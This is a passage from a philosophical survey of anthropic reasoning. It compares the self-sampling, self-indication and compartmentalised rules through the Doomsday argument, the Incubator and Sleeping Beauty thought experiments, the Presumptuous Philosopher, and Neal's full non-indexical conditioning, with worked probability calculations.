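A larger version of the step from 1/2 to 2/3 is the consequence that Bostrom and others find hardest to believe. If tails created a thousand agents instead of two, seeing a 1 would raise an agent's credence in heads to about 0.999. The *Doomsday argument* applies this reasoning to the human species. The astrophysicist Brandon Carter thought of the argument first, and Leslie first set it out clearly in print.

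*The Doomsday Argument*, also from Bostrom's book, gives a version with two hypotheses about how many humans there will ever have been. One is 200 billion and the other is 200 trillion. Suppose that after considering wars, asteroids and so on, you give the smaller total a probability of 5% and the larger one 95%. You then take into account your *birth rank*, your place in the order in which humans are born, which is about 60 billion. By the self-sampling rule, the probability of having any particular rank is one divided by the total, so your credence in the smaller total becomes

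$$\frac{0.05 \times \frac{1}{2\times10^{11}}}{0.05 \times \frac{1}{2\times10^{11}} + 0.95 \times \frac{1}{2\times10^{14}}} \approx 0.98$$

The rank is possible on both hypotheses but a thousand times more probable on the smaller one. Bostrom compares this to drawing a ball from an urn that is equally likely to hold ten numbered balls or a million. If you draw ball number 7, you should be 99.999% confident that the urn holds ten.

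The physicist Richard Gott published a version that doesn't use prior probabilities. He assumes we are at a random point in the sequence of human births and infers with 95% confidence that between 1.5 billion and 2.3 trillion births are still to come. Bostrom rejects this version because it ignores other information that obviously matters. For example, Gott applies the same method to Stonehenge, but someone who has explosives and plans to blow it up tonight should not use that method to estimate how long it will last. Leslie's version, which the calculation above follows, starts from the prior probabilities that the other information supports. It shows only that the risk of humanity ending soon is greater than we thought before considering our birth rank.

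### Are two hypotheses enough?

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, in *Reasoning about doom*, finds the usual formulation so flawed that it is hard to use in teaching. He takes a version in which the total is either 100 billion or 100 trillion, with equal priors, and a birth rank of about 50 billion gives the smaller total a probability of 0.999. His first complaint is that these are not the only possible totals. Suppose instead that every total from 1 to $10^{100}$ is equally probable beforehand. After taking the birth rank into account, the probability of a total $k$ (at least as large as the rank) is

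$$P(N=k)=\frac{c}{k}$$

for some constant $c$. Any one small total is still more probable than any one large total, but there are far more large ones. The probability of exactly 100 billion is about the same as that of a total within 500 of 100 trillion. On these assumptions we are very unlikely to be in the second half of all humans; the probability works out at less than half a percent.

Bostrom's reply to a similar objection from Kevin Korb and Jonathan Oliver also answers this one. The argument is that learning one's birth rank shifts probability toward smaller totals, and adding hypotheses doesn't remove that shift. In Korb and Oliver's example, which allows totals up to about two trillion, the birth rank lowers the expected total from roughly a trillion to 562 billion. The shift is much larger in Schwarz's example, where the median total falls from about $5\times10^{99}$ to about $2\times10^{55}$.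 That is still an enormous number of people, so Schwarz is right that the result needn't alarm anyone, but it comes from a prior that already made an astronomically large total almost certain.

Schwarz also objects that we know much more than our birth rank. If a colony of bacteria has doubled every hour for days, we expect it to keep growing for a while, and the growth of the human population is evidence of the same kind. A defender can include this evidence in the prior, as Leslie does. Knowing a lot about yourself doesn't by itself prevent you from treating yourself as a random sample, just as a numbered ball is still a random draw after someone has examined its molecules. So this objection counts against quoting 0.999 as the probability of doom, but not against raising that probability because of our birth rank.

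Schwarz's improved example avoids both of his complaints. We have built a device that will destroy humanity if a certain digit of a physical constant is even, and ensure its survival for millions of years if the digit is odd. Nobody has measured the digit. It seems reasonable to give each possibility a probability of 1/2, but the self-sampling rule, applied to everyone who will ever live, makes us almost certain that the digit is even and the device will destroy us. Isaacs and colleagues describe a device with a known one-in-a-million chance of destroying life on Earth. If it doesn't, humanity will last a billion years and spread beyond the galaxy. The rule makes us nearly certain that the device will destroy life.

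### Thomas on what the chances apply to

Thomas (2021), in *Doomsday and Objective Chance*, rejects the Doomsday argument because he thinks it applies a known chance to the wrong state of information. In his example, there is a 1/2 chance of *early doom*, with 100 billion people in total, and a 1/2 chance of *late doom*, with 100 quadrillion. You learn that you are the 70 billionth person. The Doomsday argument sets your credence in early doom at 1/2 before you learn this and raises it afterwards, whereas Thomas thinks your credence should be 1/2 after you learn it.

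His reason is that the rule of matching credence to known chance was meant for ordinary people, who know who they are and roughly when they live. So he applies it when the evidence is *fully self-locating*, meaning it leaves at most one live centre in each world. Your birth rank is evidence of this kind if everyone has the same lifespan. Your credence in early doom should then equal its chance, 1/2. If you reached that credence by conditionalising on your rank, you must previously have favoured late doom by a million to one.

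That earlier confidence looks absurd, but Thomas replies that a surprising credence shouldn't worry us much when it belongs to somebody in so exotic a position as having no idea where they are in history. This reply is good for people reading about Doomsday, but less good for an agent in Incubator, which is in that position when it starts. Thomas's principle gives heads 1/2 once the agent has seen a 1, and would also give heads 1/2 if the agent learned only that it was at H1 or T2. So H1 must be exactly as probable as T1 and as T2, and the agent's credence in heads before it sees a number is 1/3.

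### Replies open to a defender

Thomas's principle applies to chances, and he acknowledges that not every prior is a chance. The digit in Schwarz's example is already fixed, and when we say it is "equally likely" to be even or odd, we may not have said what information we are assuming. Thomas suggests that such judgements usually take our place in the world for granted. Even an angel who hasn't yet looked at the universe knows that he is in heaven. If the judgement already takes our birth rank into account, learning that rank can't change the probabilities. A defender can insist that the priors are for someone who has no idea where they are, and then the shift follows, but the defender must still explain why such a person should have equal priors.

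A defender can also point to a difficulty that Thomas admits. Suppose that the people in late doom form a million distant groups, each a duplicate of the whole population of early doom. Then you couldn't learn from ordinary evidence which group you were in. Thomas accepts that, on his view, you should then be extremely confident in late doom, however well you know your surroundings.

Other philosophers object that our existence is evidence for larger totals, and that this exactly cancels the evidence for smaller totals from our birth rank. Simpson (2016), in *Apocalypse Now?*, presents a version of the argument meant to withstand this objection. He averages over the ways observers could be distributed in space, and finds that a preference for more observers overall then does not change how many we should expect locally.

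Knowing about other species can weaken the argument. Suppose we knew of a million civilisations with 200 billion members each and a million with 200 trillion each, and that ours was one of them. We would be a thousand times more likely to find ourselves human if humanity were one of the large ones, but a thousand times less likely to be among its first 200 billion members. Bostrom shows that these factors cancel, leaving our original probabilities unchanged. Merely suspecting that there are aliens doesn't have this effect, because if we don't know what fraction of species die out early, our early birth rank is evidence that the fraction is high. So even someone who accepts the self-sampling rule can't tell how far the argument applies to humanity without knowing something about other species.

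Bostrom thinks the Doomsday argument fails, though not for most of the reasons people give. He puts people who know they are early in a different reference class from people who come later, as with the narrower class in Incubator. Someone can therefore reject the self-indication rule without accepting the Doomsday argument. Bostrom and Ćirković make this point in *The Doomsday Argument and the Self-Indication Assumption*, replying to the physicist Ken Olum. Leslie is willing to accept the argument's conclusions. His position seems to me more consistent for someone who adopted the self-sampling rule because of Incubator, since Bostrom's alternative gives up the step from 1/2 to 2/3 that made Incubator an argument for the rule.

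### "I could not have found otherwise"

No agent could have found that it did not exist. This might show that an agent's existence has an ur-prior of 1, or only that nobody ever observes their own absence. In a variation of Incubator, heads creates one agent and tails creates none. If you find yourself in a cell, you should be certain that the coin landed heads, even though the ur-prior of heads was only 1/2 and you could not have found yourself absent. So a fact can be evidence for someone who could never have observed its opposite.

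The self-sampling rule gives this answer too, because it treats the empty tails world like the world of the Zero card, so your existence has a prior probability of only 1/2. In general, the rule makes that probability equal to the probability that there are any agents. Bostrom agrees that your existence is evidence against hypotheses on which there would probably be no observers, but he thinks it is no further evidence about how many there are. On this view, if a world has agents, you are certain to be one of them, whether it has one agent or a trillion.

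This could be correct, but the reason can't be that people are unable to observe their own absence, because that is just as true when the alternative is an empty world. The fact that only actual observers think of themselves as samples doesn't help either. It describes who does the reasoning, and people who think their existence is evidence for worlds with many observers can agree with it.

Thomas thinks it reasonable to hold that each of us knows a priori that we exist. Existence would then have an ur-prior of 1 and, as he points out, no evidential weight. But his principle still gives heads a probability of 1/3 in the dark. The self-sampling rule's answer of 1/2 requires a separate assumption, that the coin's chances should guide an agent that doesn't yet know which cell it is in. Bostrom accepts this assumption mainly because the agent would otherwise favour the more crowded world before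 it had seen anything but darkness.

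## The view that existence is evidence: the self-indication rule

The *self-indication rule* says that an agent in the dark should favour the more crowded world, which is the conclusion Bostrom wanted to avoid. Its defenders reason that the agent might not have existed. They argue that any particular agent is more likely to exist if the coin lands tails, which creates two agents, than if it lands heads, which creates only one, so an agent that finds itself existing has evidence for tails.

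### The rule and its answers in Incubator

This reasoning needs a prior probability of not being an agent, and the null centre provides a place to put it. Isaacs and colleagues write the rule by giving every ordinary centre $i$ in every world $w$ the same conditional probability:

$$\Pr(i \mid w) = \frac{1}{N}$$

Here $N$ is the largest number of ordinary centres in any world. A world with $N$ ordinary centres has no probability left over, and a world with fewer assigns the remainder to its null centre.

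In Incubator, $N$ is 2. The tails world has two agents, so its null centre gets nothing. The heads world has only one, so half of its probability goes to H0, the possibility that the coin landed heads and you are not an agent:

| Centre | Coin | Who one is | Ur-prior | In the dark | After seeing "1" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H0 | heads | not an agent | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| H1 | heads | the agent in cell 1 | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
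| T1 | tails | the agent in cell 1 | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| T2 | tails | the agent in cell 2 | 1/4 | 1/3 | 0 |

Heads and tails each start at 1/2 because the coin is fair. The agent in the dark rules out H0, which leaves three equally probable centres, so its credence in heads is 1/3. When it sees the number 1, it also rules out T2, and its credence in heads rises to 1/2. The self-sampling rule gives 1/2 and then 2/3. Seeing the number doubles the odds on heads under both rules, so they disagree only about what the agent's credence should be before it sees the number.

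The exact value of $N$ doesn't affect these answers, because it scales all the ordinary centres equally. After conditionalising, the agent's credence in a world is proportional to

$$\Pr(w) \times \text{number of live centres in } w$$

Dead centres don't count, so the agent doesn't have to choose a reference class. The prior still matters, though. If the coin had only a 1/10 chance of landing tails, the agent in the dark would have a credence of 2/11 in tails, so the rule would favour the less crowded world.

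### Cancelling the Doomsday shift

In Bostrom's version of the Doomsday argument, the smaller total of humans had a prior of 5%, and the larger total was a thousand times as big. So before you consider your birth rank, the self-indication rule lowers your credence in the smaller total to about 0.005%. Learning your rank then favours the smaller total by the same factor of a thousand, which brings your credence back to 5%. For a world with $n(w)$ people, the two factors are

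$$\Pr(w) \times n(w) \times \frac{1}{n(w)} = \Pr(w)$$

Bostrom's *Anthropic Bias* (2002) credits Dennis Dieks with first using something like this rule against the Doomsday argument, in 1992. It credits Kopf, Krtouš and Page with showing two years later that the rule exactly cancels the argument's effect. Bostrom thinks adopting the rule just for this purpose would beg the question.

The rule can still support pessimism about humanity for other reasons. Katja Grace has argued that if something prevents most planets from producing civilisations that spread through space, the rule favours an obstacle that comes late, after the stage we have reached, because more observers like us would then exist. Adelstein (2024), in *Alternatives to the Self-Indication Assumption Are Doomed*, accepts that the rule favours late obstacles when everything else is equal, but replies that it may not be. For example,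 if the universe contains infinitely many people anyway, a late obstacle doesn't increase their number.

### Was anyone guaranteed to exist?

In *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers*, Olum (2000) compares being created with being chosen for an experiment. You are one of many volunteers, each in a separate waiting room. An experimenter tosses a fair coin and picks ten volunteers if it lands heads or a thousand if it lands tails. In one version she picks people at random. If she picks you, your credence in tails should be 0.99, because you were a hundred times more likely to be picked if the coin landed tails. In the other version she has guaranteed you a place, so being picked is no evidence about the coin and your credence stays at 1/2.

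You then learn that you are in one of the first ten rooms. Your credence in heads should now be 1/2 if she picked at random and 0.99 if you had a guaranteed place. The self-indication rule treats being created like being picked at random, and the self-sampling rule treats it like having a guaranteed place.

Olum thinks creation must be like the random version because everyone in it is in the same position. The experimenter can guarantee places to at most ten people, since she may need only ten. If the coin lands tails, the other 990 had no guarantee and shouldn't reason as if they had one. A defender of the self-sampling rule can answer that nobody waits in a pool to be created, so neither version is a good model of creation. This is a fair reply to the analogy, but it also removes the guarantee as a reason for staying at 1/2.

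Olum's second argument varies the number of people. Tails creates ten billion people and heads creates some smaller number $N$, which you know. If $N$ is 0, you can be certain of tails. If $N$ is 1 or more, the self-sampling rule gives heads 1/2, however small $N$ is. The self-indication rule gives heads

$$\frac{N}{N+10^{10}}$$

which is already close to zero when $N$ is 1. A defender of the self-sampling rule could say that a world with one observer differs in kind from a world with none. It does, if the evidence is that somebody exists. But your evidence is that you exist, and it isn't obvious why that should fit a world with one person as well as it fits a world with ten billion.

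### Existential bias

Hansen (2023), in *Existential Bias*, finds a similar guarantee in two models of how an agent gets its evidence. In the first, by Joseph Halpern, Nature makes a series of choices. Suppose history will contain either one trillion or two trillion people. If Nature first chooses the total, with a chance of 1/2 each, and then chooses your birth rank from those available, learning that you are in the first trillion raises your credence in the smaller total from 1/2 to 2/3. Nature might instead choose your rank first, out of two trillion. If the rank is in the first trillion, each total then has a chance of 1/2. Otherwise, the total has to be two trillion. With this order, the same information raises your credence in the smaller total from 1/4 to 1/2.

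In both versions, you are certain to get a birth rank that somebody actually has. Hansen calls this mistake *existential bias*, a failure to take proper account of your own existence as evidence. He agrees that you should be certain you exist, but he sees no reason to think you had to exist.

In his alternative, Nature independently chooses whether the total is one or two trillion and whether you are a possible person from the first trillion or the second. Each of the four combinations has a probability of 1/4. You exist in all of them except the one where the total is one trillion and you belong to the second trillion. Conditionalising on your existence lowers the probability of the smaller total from 1/2 to 1/3, and learning that you are in the first trillion returns it to 1/2. The four combinations are the four rows of the Incubator table with different labels.

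Learning who you are doesn't always undo the effect of learning that you exist. Hansen considers a quantum measurement that can come out Up or Down. On one theory, only one result occurs, and each has a 1/2 chance. On the Everettian, or many-worlds, theory, both occur in separate branches. If each theory starts at 1/2, and you are equally likely to be the possible observer of either result, the probability that the first theory is true and you exist is 1/4, while the probability that many-worlds is true and you exist is 1/2. Your existence therefore raises the probability of many-worlds to 2/3. Seeing that the result was Up leaves it at 2/3, because this rules out half of the remaining probability for each theory.

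The other model is Darren Bradley's, and it has a subtler bias. Bradley asks whether our existence is evidence for two universes rather than one, when each universe has a 1/2 chance of being hospitable to life. He allows that there might have been nobody, but he assumes that if anyone exists, you do, which Hansen likens to Nature putting your soul at the front of the queue. Bradley gives two universes a probability of 3/5. Hansen gives 2/3, and would still give 2/3 if every universe were certain to be hospitable. The self-sampling rule includes Bradley's assumption for worlds with agents in them, so Hansen's complaint applies directly to that rule too.

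Hansen calls the picture of souls waiting for bodies metaphysically implausible but adequate for modelling. It raises the question of which possible people to include. In Incubator, the agent that heads would put in cell 1 might be a different possible person from the one tails would put there. There would then be three possible people instead of two, and you would have a 1/3 chance of being each. The probability of heads would still be 1/3 before you learn your cell number and 1/2 after you learn that it is 1, so the answers don't depend on whether the two agents are the same possible person.

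A more basic objection is that no rational agent could be ignorant of its own existence, so a prior for that state of ignorance is illegitimate. Hansen replies by imagining another rational agent who exists necessarily, has priors you approve of, and is bound to find out if you are created. Before finding out, the agent should think your creation more probable if there will be more people. When it learns that you were created, it should therefore raise its credence that there will be more people. Hansen argues that if the agent ends up with the same evidence as you, you should be willing to adopt its credences.

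This argument answers Bostrom's point that you could never have learned that you didn't exist, since the other agent could have learned that you didn't. But it assumes that your evidence "I exist" is equivalent to the other agent's evidence that a particular person exists. Someone who prefers the self-sampling rule will deny this, because you didn't pick yourself out before checking whether you existed.

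### Counting observers in possible universes

Azhar and colleagues arrive at the same weighting in cosmology without considering whether anyone might not have existed. They start with a theory that assigns probabilities to several possible universes. To make predictions for an observer, they imagine a very long list of universes in which each possible one appears in proportion to its probability. The observer should reason as if she were chosen at random from everyone in these universes who shares her subjective state, meaning all her beliefs about herself and her surroundings.

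In their example, universe 1 has a probability of 1/3 and contains one such observer, who will have a heart attack within a day. Universe 2 has a probability of 2/3 and contains two, one of whom will have a heart attack. In a list of 300 universes there would be about 100 matching observers in universes of the first kind and 400 in the second, and 300 of these 500 would have a heart attack. So each observer should expect one with a probability of 60%. Weighting the universes only by their probabilities would give about 67%. In general, the probability that she is in universe $U$ is proportional to

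$$P(U) \times n(U,S)$$

where $n(U,S)$ is the number of observers in $U$ with her subjective state $S$, counted at an instant.

They also argue that treating yourself as typical maximises the fraction of observers expected to reach correct conclusions. In an example they borrow from the physicist Alexander Vilenkin, people at a conference must bet on the colour of their own hats, which they can't see. If 80% of the hats are white and everyone bets on white, 80% will win. This is a good reason to treat everyone in a known population equally, but it doesn't by itself show how to compare populations of different sizes. If every agent in repeated runs of Incubator guesses tails, for example, two thirds of all the agents will be right, but the guess will be right in only half of the runs.

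Azhar and colleagues deny that their method commits them to the self-indication rule. They count observers to work out what a theory predicts, but they don't make a theory more probable because it has more observers. This distinction is hard to maintain in Incubator. If a fair coin determines how many agents the machine makes, their method gives a credence of 1/3 that it made only one. If an unmeasured constant of nature determines the number instead, and two equally probable theories disagree about the constant's value, that credence would apparently be 1/2. The agent in the dark knows just as little about the constant as about the coin, so it is odd that its existence should be evidence about one and not the other.

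### The Presumptuous Philosopher

Azhar and colleagues want the distinction because of the Presumptuous Philosopher, a thought experiment from *Anthropic Bias*. In it, physicists have narrowed the search for a final theory to two candidates, both of which describe a finite universe. The first implies that there are a trillion trillion observers, and the second implies a trillion times as many. The theoretical evidence favours neither, and the physicists are about to run a simple experiment that will refute one of them. A philosopher tells them the experiment is unnecessary because the second theory is already about a trillion times more likely to be true.

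The self-indication rule implies that the philosopher is right. In the Doomsday argument, knowing your birth rank cancels the rule's effect, but nobody in this story knows their rank among all the observers in the universe, so the effect remains. Bostrom can't find a relevant difference between this case and Incubator, so he rejects the rule in both.

Olum accepts the philosopher's reasoning but suggests the two theories might not start out equally probable. If a stranger offers to repay your dollar with ten million dollars tomorrow, you should refuse, and the more he promises, the more firmly you should refuse. Perhaps a theory likewise becomes less probable in proportion to the size of the universe it describes. That penalty would cancel the advantage that the philosopher's reasoning gives to the theory with the larger universe.

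Bostrom and Ćirković object that scientific preferences for simplicity count against extra assumptions, not extra matter, and that cosmologists readily accept enormous universes. They also change the case so that a penalty on size makes no difference, because two new theories agree about how big the universe is but one implies a trillion times more observers per unit of volume. The philosopher bets ten thousand dollars against one thousand on the more crowded theory. An experiment with a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong goes against him, and he loses the bet, but he decides that the experiment was probably wrong and bets again. Olum could penalise theories for their number of observers instead, but this would cancel the self-indication rule wherever the penalty applied and bring back the Doomsday shift.

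The story stipulates that the philosopher loses his bet, so the loss makes him look foolish without showing that his reasoning was wrong. If he held one ticket in a fair lottery with a trillion tickets, he would be right to distrust a report that he had won from a source that errs one time in a million. Whether his bet was reasonable depends on whether existing gives him evidence as strong as knowing the number of tickets.

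### Accepting the result

Hansen thinks it does, and says he would reason as the philosopher does. To stay at 1/2, you must think your own existence equally probable on both theories. But you can't think this about every possible person, because their probabilities of existing add up to the expected number of people, which is a trillion times larger on the second theory. So you would have to treat yourself as an exception, which Hansen considers the truly presumptuous view. As with his necessary agent, the argument depends on treating your existence like that of a particular possible person.

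Adelstein supports this treatment with a story about eggs. Out of an astronomical number of eggs, either all hatch into people or only a few million do. Someone who hatches seems to have strong evidence that they all hatched. The reasoning is clearly sound if the people spent a few seconds inside their eggs beforehand, thinking about their chances. Adelstein claims that those few seconds can't matter. Defenders of the self-sampling rule will say that they matter a great deal, because in that version everyone exists whether or not their egg hatches, so hatching happens to someone who already exists.

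His argument that rival rules are presumptuous too is stronger. Suppose archaeologists find strong evidence that quadrillions of prehistoric humans lived, all much like us. A philosopher using the self-sampling rule could tell them that their evidence is probably misleading, because if so many people had come before us, we would be very unlikely to find ourselves this late. Bostrom's own story of Adam and Eve has a similar result. They know they are the first two people and that having a child would lead to billions of descendants. They firmly resolve to have a child unless a wounded deer limps past their cave. If they count all those possible descendants in their reference class, they should expect the deer under the self-sampling rule.

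The self-indication rule has no such result, because Adam and Eve know their birth ranks. Adelstein concludes that under this rule, the number of people a future event would create is never a reason to be confident that it will happen. This is true as long as the agent can tell that the event is still in the future. The rule can make an agent very confident that an improbable past event happened if it would have led to more people. Adelstein thinks this is no stranger than inferring the past from any other evidence.

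He also claims that only the self-indication rule avoids these results. But an agent in Incubator could answer 1/2 both in the dark and after seeing a 1, with no Doomsday shift. Adelstein objects to such views, as noted earlier, that an agent can't give both answers and conditionalise on the number.

Even someone who accepts the rule might want the experiment to go ahead, because, as Adelstein points out, nobody should be certain of a disputed philosophical principle. If you are 50% confident in the self-indication rule, and would otherwise think the two theories equally probable, your overall credence in the less crowded theory is about 1/4. This makes the rule easier to accept in practice, but it doesn't make the philosopher's conclusion any more plausible if the rule is true.

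### Infinite populations

Suppose the universe has finitely many observers under one hypothesis and infinitely many under another, and both hypotheses have a prior probability above zero. Bostrom points out that the self-indication rule then gives the infinite hypothesis a probability of 1. But whether the universe is infinite seems to be an open scientific question that an agent couldn't settle by noticing that it exists.

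The formula can fail even when every world is finite. It needs a largest number of centres $N$, and there may not be one. Suppose the machine in Incubator tosses its coin until it lands heads, and makes $2^k$ agents if this happens on toss $k$. The chance of each $k$ is $2^{-k}$, so its weight under the rule is

$$2^{-k} \times 2^k = 1$$

The agent in the dark would have to give the same credence to infinitely many values of $k$, and no such credences can add up to 1. If it then sees that it is in cell 1, each value of $k$ has just one live centre, so the rule gives each value its ordinary chance. The rule therefore yields sensible credences for an agent that knows its cell number but none for an agent that has just started. The self-sampling rule avoids this problem because it only requires each world to have finitely many centres.

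Comparing two infinite populations is harder still. *Anthropic reasoning in infinite worlds* gives the example of wondering whether you live on a planet or are a Boltzmann brain. A spatially infinite universe may contain infinitely many observers of both kinds with exactly your experience, and it is unclear how to compare the two infinities, or whether the number of such observers is the right thing to compare. Cosmologists call a version of this difficulty the *measure problem*. Azhar and colleagues set it aside, and expect their method to work for infinite universes once somebody solves it.

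Adelstein welcomes the preference for infinite populations. He thinks the rule strongly supports the hypothesis that every possible person exists, since that would guarantee your existence. He notes that some views imply this hypothesis for independent reasons, such as Lewis's view that all possible worlds are as real as ours. But the rule gives no reason to prefer one hypothesis over another when both guarantee your existence in this way. After a second in a dark cell, an agent that followed Adelstein would be nearly certain that every possible person exists. It would still need another principle to work out where among them it was likely to be.

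## The view that self-location says nothing about the world

Under both of the rules so far, an agent in Incubator learns something about the coin when it sees that it is in cell 1. Under the self-indication rule, its existence is also evidence about the coin. A third view is that neither fact should affect what the agent believes about the coin. Cell 1 would have contained an agent however the coin landed, so an agent that sees it is in cell 1 learns who it is but nothing about what the world contains.

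### The compartmentalised rule

Meacham (2008), in *Sleeping Beauty and the Dynamics of De Se Beliefs*, turns this idea into a rule with two stages. The agent first rules out every world in which nobody has its total evidence, and scales up its credences in the remaining worlds in proportion. It then divides its credence in each world among the live centres there. Its credence in a world $w$ is therefore proportional to

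$$\Pr(w) \times \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } w \text{ has at least one live centre}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

So learning "I am F" should change the agent's credences about the world exactly as learning "someone is F" would. *Sleeping Beauty Reconsidered* (Halpern 2018) derives the same rule from a model that computer scientists use for agents that may not know what time it is. Meacham divides a world's credence among the centres the agent has not ruled out, in proportion to their priors, while Halpern thinks the problem may give no basis for dividing it. Their disagreement does not affect what the agent should think about the coin.

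In Incubator, both worlds contain someone in the dark, so the agent's credence in heads is 1/2. Both worlds also contain someone who sees a 1, so the credence stays at 1/2 when the lights come on. If the agent divides the tails world's credence equally, T1 and T2 have 1/4 each in the dark. Seeing the 1 rules out T2, and all of its 1/4 goes to T1 rather than H1.

An agent that gives both of these answers can't be conditionalising on the number. In the dark, its credence in heads given that it is in cell 1 is 2/3, but when it learns that it is in cell 1, its credence in heads becomes 1/2. Halpern accepts this because he thinks learning that something is true can differ from its being true. He borrows an example about a man who thinks his wife is much cleverer than he is. The man thinks that if she is unfaithful, he will very probably never learn of it, but if he does learn of it, he will be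 certain that he has. The example works because learning that she is unfaithful tells him more than the fact itself. It is harder to see what more the agent in cell 1 learns, since it always knew that the lights would come on and show it a number.

Isaacs and colleagues show that the rule can nevertheless come from an ur-prior over centres. For any ordinary centre $i$ in world $w$,

$$\Pr(i \mid w) = \frac{1}{t(i)\,T}$$

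where $T$ is the number of different bodies of evidence that agents could have, and $t(i)$ is the number of centres in $w$ with the same evidence as $i$. In Incubator there are three such bodies of evidence: being in the dark, seeing a 1 and seeing a 2. Each gets a third of each world's probability. Nobody sees a 2 in the heads world, so that third goes to the null centre. Conditionalising this ur-prior on being in the dark gives heads 1/2, and so does conditionalising it on seeing a 1. The agent can therefore follow ur-prior conditionalisation at both moments, even though it doesn't get from one credence to the other by conditionalising.

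### What the rule avoids

The compartmentalised rule gives no Doomsday shift, because someone has your birth rank whether humanity ends early or late. It doesn't support the Presumptuous Philosopher either, if both of his theories imply that someone has his evidence. Halpern gives a smaller example of the kind of inference the rule blocks. Suppose a coin has a 99% chance of landing heads, in which case you wake once. If it lands tails, you wake 9,900 times and remember none of the earlier wakings. Weighting each outcome by its number of wakings would make you 99% confident of tails each time you woke.

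Meacham also considers how beliefs change from moment to moment. Suppose scientists toss a fair coin. If it lands tails, they create a number of brains in vats every noon, in exactly your state of mind, and destroy half that number every midnight. If it lands heads, they do nothing. An agent that becomes more confident of tails whenever duplicates appear will end up almost certain of tails. One that ignores their appearance but conditionalises on not being one of those destroyed will end up almost certain of heads. Under the compartmentalised rule, the agent stays at 1/2, which seems right if it has only noticed time passing.

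### One case under three rules

Isaacs and colleagues compare the three rules using three worlds, each with a prior of 1/3. World 1 contains one person, in a black room. World 2 contains one person, in a white room. World 3 contains two people in black rooms and one in a white room. You find yourself in a black room and know nothing else about your position.

| Rule | What multiplies a world's prior | World 1 | World 2 | World 3 |
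|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compartmentalised | 1 if anyone is in a black room, otherwise 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Self-indication | number of people in black rooms | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 |
| Self-sampling | fraction of people in black rooms | 3/5 | 0 | 2/5 |

All three rules exclude world 2. They differ on world 3 because it has twice as many people in black rooms as world 1, but a smaller fraction of its people are in them. Under the compartmentalised rule, neither fact matters.

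However, the rule doesn't always treat large and small worlds alike. Isaacs and colleagues imagine reading one particular 410-page book of random-looking text. You think there is either a single universe or, with a prior of one in a million, a collection of $10^{100}$ independent universes. It is extremely improbable either way that anyone reads exactly this book, but it is nearly $10^{100}$ times more probable if there are that many universes. The compartmentalised rule uses only the fact that someone reads it, so under this rule you should become almost certain that there are many universes. Reading a history of the Napoleonic wars would have much the same effect. The rule was meant to stop us from learning about the world by learning who we are, but it makes nearly any detailed experience evidence that the world is large.

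### Conditioning on everything you remember

Neal (2006), in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, welcomes part of this result. He thinks you should condition only on the fact that *someone* has all your knowledge and memories. This is the compartmentalised rule with the added requirement that the agent include all its evidence, however irrelevant it seems.

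In his example, you are one of an unknown number of people in an experiment, and every number from 1 to 20 is equally probable beforehand. Each person tosses a coin three times, and you get heads, tails, tails. If you condition only on someone getting this sequence, the probability that you are the only subject is 0.0093 and the probability that there are 20 subjects is 0.0690. But you also know that someone with your age, your hair colour and your opinion of rice pudding got the sequence. If each subject has a tiny chance $\epsilon$ of matching your whole description, the chance that at least one of $n$ subjects matches it is

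$$1-(1-\epsilon)^n \approx n\epsilon$$

The probability of $n$ subjects is then $n/210$, which ranges from 0.0048 to 0.0952. Treating your own recruitment as evidence gives the same probabilities.

The same calculation applies to Incubator. Suppose each agent independently has a chance $\epsilon$ of having exactly the experience you are having in the dark. The chance that someone has it is $\epsilon$ if the coin landed heads and $2\epsilon-\epsilon^2$ if it landed tails, so your credence in heads should be

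$$\frac{\epsilon}{\epsilon+2\epsilon-\epsilon^2}=\frac{1}{3-\epsilon}$$

If the two agents must have the same experience, $\epsilon$ is 1 and the answer is 1/2. If the experience is detailed enough to be rare, the answer is almost exactly 1/3 and returns to 1/2 when you see that you are in cell 1. Neal's rule therefore agrees with the self-indication rule when evidence is rare, although he never treats the agent's existence as evidence in itself.

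Neal thinks real evidence is always rare in this way. A fly may crawl up the wall one time and down it the next, and your heart rate will never be quite the same twice. He thinks exactly repeated experience is arguably impossible, and he warns against trusting thought experiments that depend on such fantastic assumptions. This is reasonable for people with long memories, but two agents that a machine has just made to the same design, and that have seen only darkness, are more likely to have the same experience. For them, Neal's rule gives 1/2.

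In a large enough universe, someone has your exact memories whichever hypothesis is true, so Neal's rule gives you no way to choose between hypotheses. Azhar and colleagues objected to the same result in the Principle of Required Certainty. Neal mostly sets such universes aside and considers only universes small enough that they are unlikely to contain a duplicate of you.

### The Prince and the sailor's child

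Neal tests rules by asking what a companion with the same information would believe. He uses the Sleeping Beauty problem, in which Beauty wakes on Monday if a fair coin lands heads, and on both Monday and Tuesday if it lands tails. A drug makes her forget the first waking, so she can't tell which day it is. Neal adds a Prince, who sleeps in the same room and takes the same drug but wakes on both days however the coin lands.

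Neal thinks that when the Prince wakes and sees Beauty awake, he should clearly have a credence of 1/3 in heads, since his chance of finding her awake was 1/2 given heads and 1 given tails. Beauty knows everything the Prince knows, so she should agree with him. Neal then asks whether it would matter if the Prince were behind a curtain, or not there at all.

This is a problem for anyone who reaches 1/2 by applying the self-sampling rule with only Beauty's wakings in the reference class. The Prince, counting only his own wakings, would get 1/3. If both count all of their wakings, they agree on 2/5, and if they also include everyone else's, they agree on roughly 1/3. In *Sleeping beauty and self-location*, Bostrom (2006) answers 1/2 both before and after Beauty learns that it is Monday, using the same change of reference class as in Incubator. Neal rejects this because it depends on such narrow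 reference classes.

Under the compartmentalised rule, the companions agree. If they ignore flies and heartbeats, it gives them both 1/2, because the Prince was certain to see Beauty awake at some point. But 1/2 looks wrong for the Prince. He wakes twice however the coin lands, and sees Beauty awake on one of these occasions if it lands heads and on both if it lands tails.

Neal gives another case with no memory loss. A sailor visits two ports, has a different woman in each, and tosses a coin to decide how many children to have. If it lands tails, he will have one child with each woman. If it lands heads, he will have only one child, with the woman whose city comes first in a guidebook he hasn't read. You are his child and know all this, but not which city comes first. The chance that your mother would have his child was 1/2 given heads and 1 given tails, so your credence in heads should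 be 1/3. If you then learn that your mother's city comes first, it should rise to 1/2.

Neal's answers seem correct, but the compartmentalised rule gives the same answers, even without rare details. You know which city you were born in, and the sailor might not have had a child there. An agent in the dark knows nothing like this about its cell. The sailor case is a good reason to use details that distinguish you from others, but it doesn't show what to believe when you have none.

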